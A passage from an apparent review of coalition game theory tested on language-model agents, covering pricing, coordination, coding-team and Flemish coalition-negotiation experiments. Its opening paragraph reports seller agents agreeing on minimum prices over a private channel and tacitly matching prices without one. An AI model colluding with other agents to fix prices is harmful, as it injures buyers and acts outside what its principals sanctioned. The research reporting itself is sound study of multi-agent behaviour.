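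Sellers do have a reason to join forces. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices exactly by watching a public list. The earlier models, in which a cartel of more than four tends to lose members, do not apply directly, because their sellers choose quantities and Anthropic's compete on price over many rounds. Anthropic gives no figures for how often a seller undercut the others or how long the agreements lasted.

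These agents may have agreed unusually easily because they were copies of one model. Anthropic found that copies often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their version of a shared project. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players get the best joint result by cooperating but each is tempted not to, the agents adopted the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at once. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and may come from different companies.

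Agents that serve one principal can also have trouble working together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Some groups had to form their own teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The results depended heavily on the model and little on these instructions. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned much of their work. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided such clashes by keeping to separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files widely and still combined most of their work. These failures are not instability in the sense of the core, because no agent had a separate interest to pursue.

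### A coalition chosen in advance

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates coalition negotiations between real parties, but does not test whether AI agents can predict which parties will form a coalition. The researchers trained versions of the model Gemma 3 on the manifestos of Flemish parties for the 2019 election. Three of these agents, representing the nationalist N-VA, the Christian Democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld, then negotiated an agreement on 22 policy areas. The researchers selected these three parties, rather than letting the agents choose their partners, because they had formed the real government. They left other combinations to future work.

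The simulation can therefore show only who shaped the agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues traced its provisions back to the manifestos and gave each party more credit the less its proposals had changed:

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% | 33.3% |

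If Gamson's law applied to policy as well as to cabinet posts, it would predict that each party's share of the policy matches its share of the seats. If policy were instead divided according to voting power, the shares would be equal, because the three parties had 70 of the 124 seats and would have lost their majority if any one had left. The simulated shares lie between these two predictions, but they are weak evidence for either because the version of the model trained for N-VA also drafted the agreement, with information about each party's voting power. This design alone could have given N-VA its lead.

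About 46% of the simulated provisions matched the real coalition agreement at least in part, and 10% matched it fully. Without simulations of other coalitions, we cannot tell whether a different set of parties would have produced as good a match. Even a correct choice of partners would have proved little, because the same three parties had governed Flanders before the election and a prediction of no change would also have been right.

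### What these experiments did not vary

The voting rule, the information a proposer sees, the model and the wording of the prompt have each changed the result of at least one of these experiments. None of the four is part of a value function. The theory bases its predictions on what each coalition can earn and how its members may divide it, but the experiments with language models have hardly varied either of these.

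None of them compared a game that has a core with a similar game that has none. A test could use the running example, letting A, B and C earn 10 together in some games and 12 in others, since the core is empty at 10 but not at 12. If agreements broke down about equally often at both totals, an empty core would be a poor predictor of trouble among AI agents, as it was in the committee experiments with people. The same agents could also play with equal shares, fixed unequal shares and free bargaining, to test whether the sharing rule matters as much as it does in theory.

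The experiments also leave open whether agents choose partners by ability. The conquest game mixed strong and weak models, but O'Neill and colleagues do not report whether strong agents allied with each other, as equal sharing would lead them to do. The experiments on how much pairs of models lose by splitting information used fixed partners. Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose among model families, but the agents had no record of how well any candidate had performed.

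The language-model experiments did not compare binding and non-binding alliances, although the trained agents' results in 2020 depended on contracts. None of the language-model experiments let principals see an alliance's terms and withdraw their agents, as the owner of a losing agent in the programming contest would probably have wanted to do.
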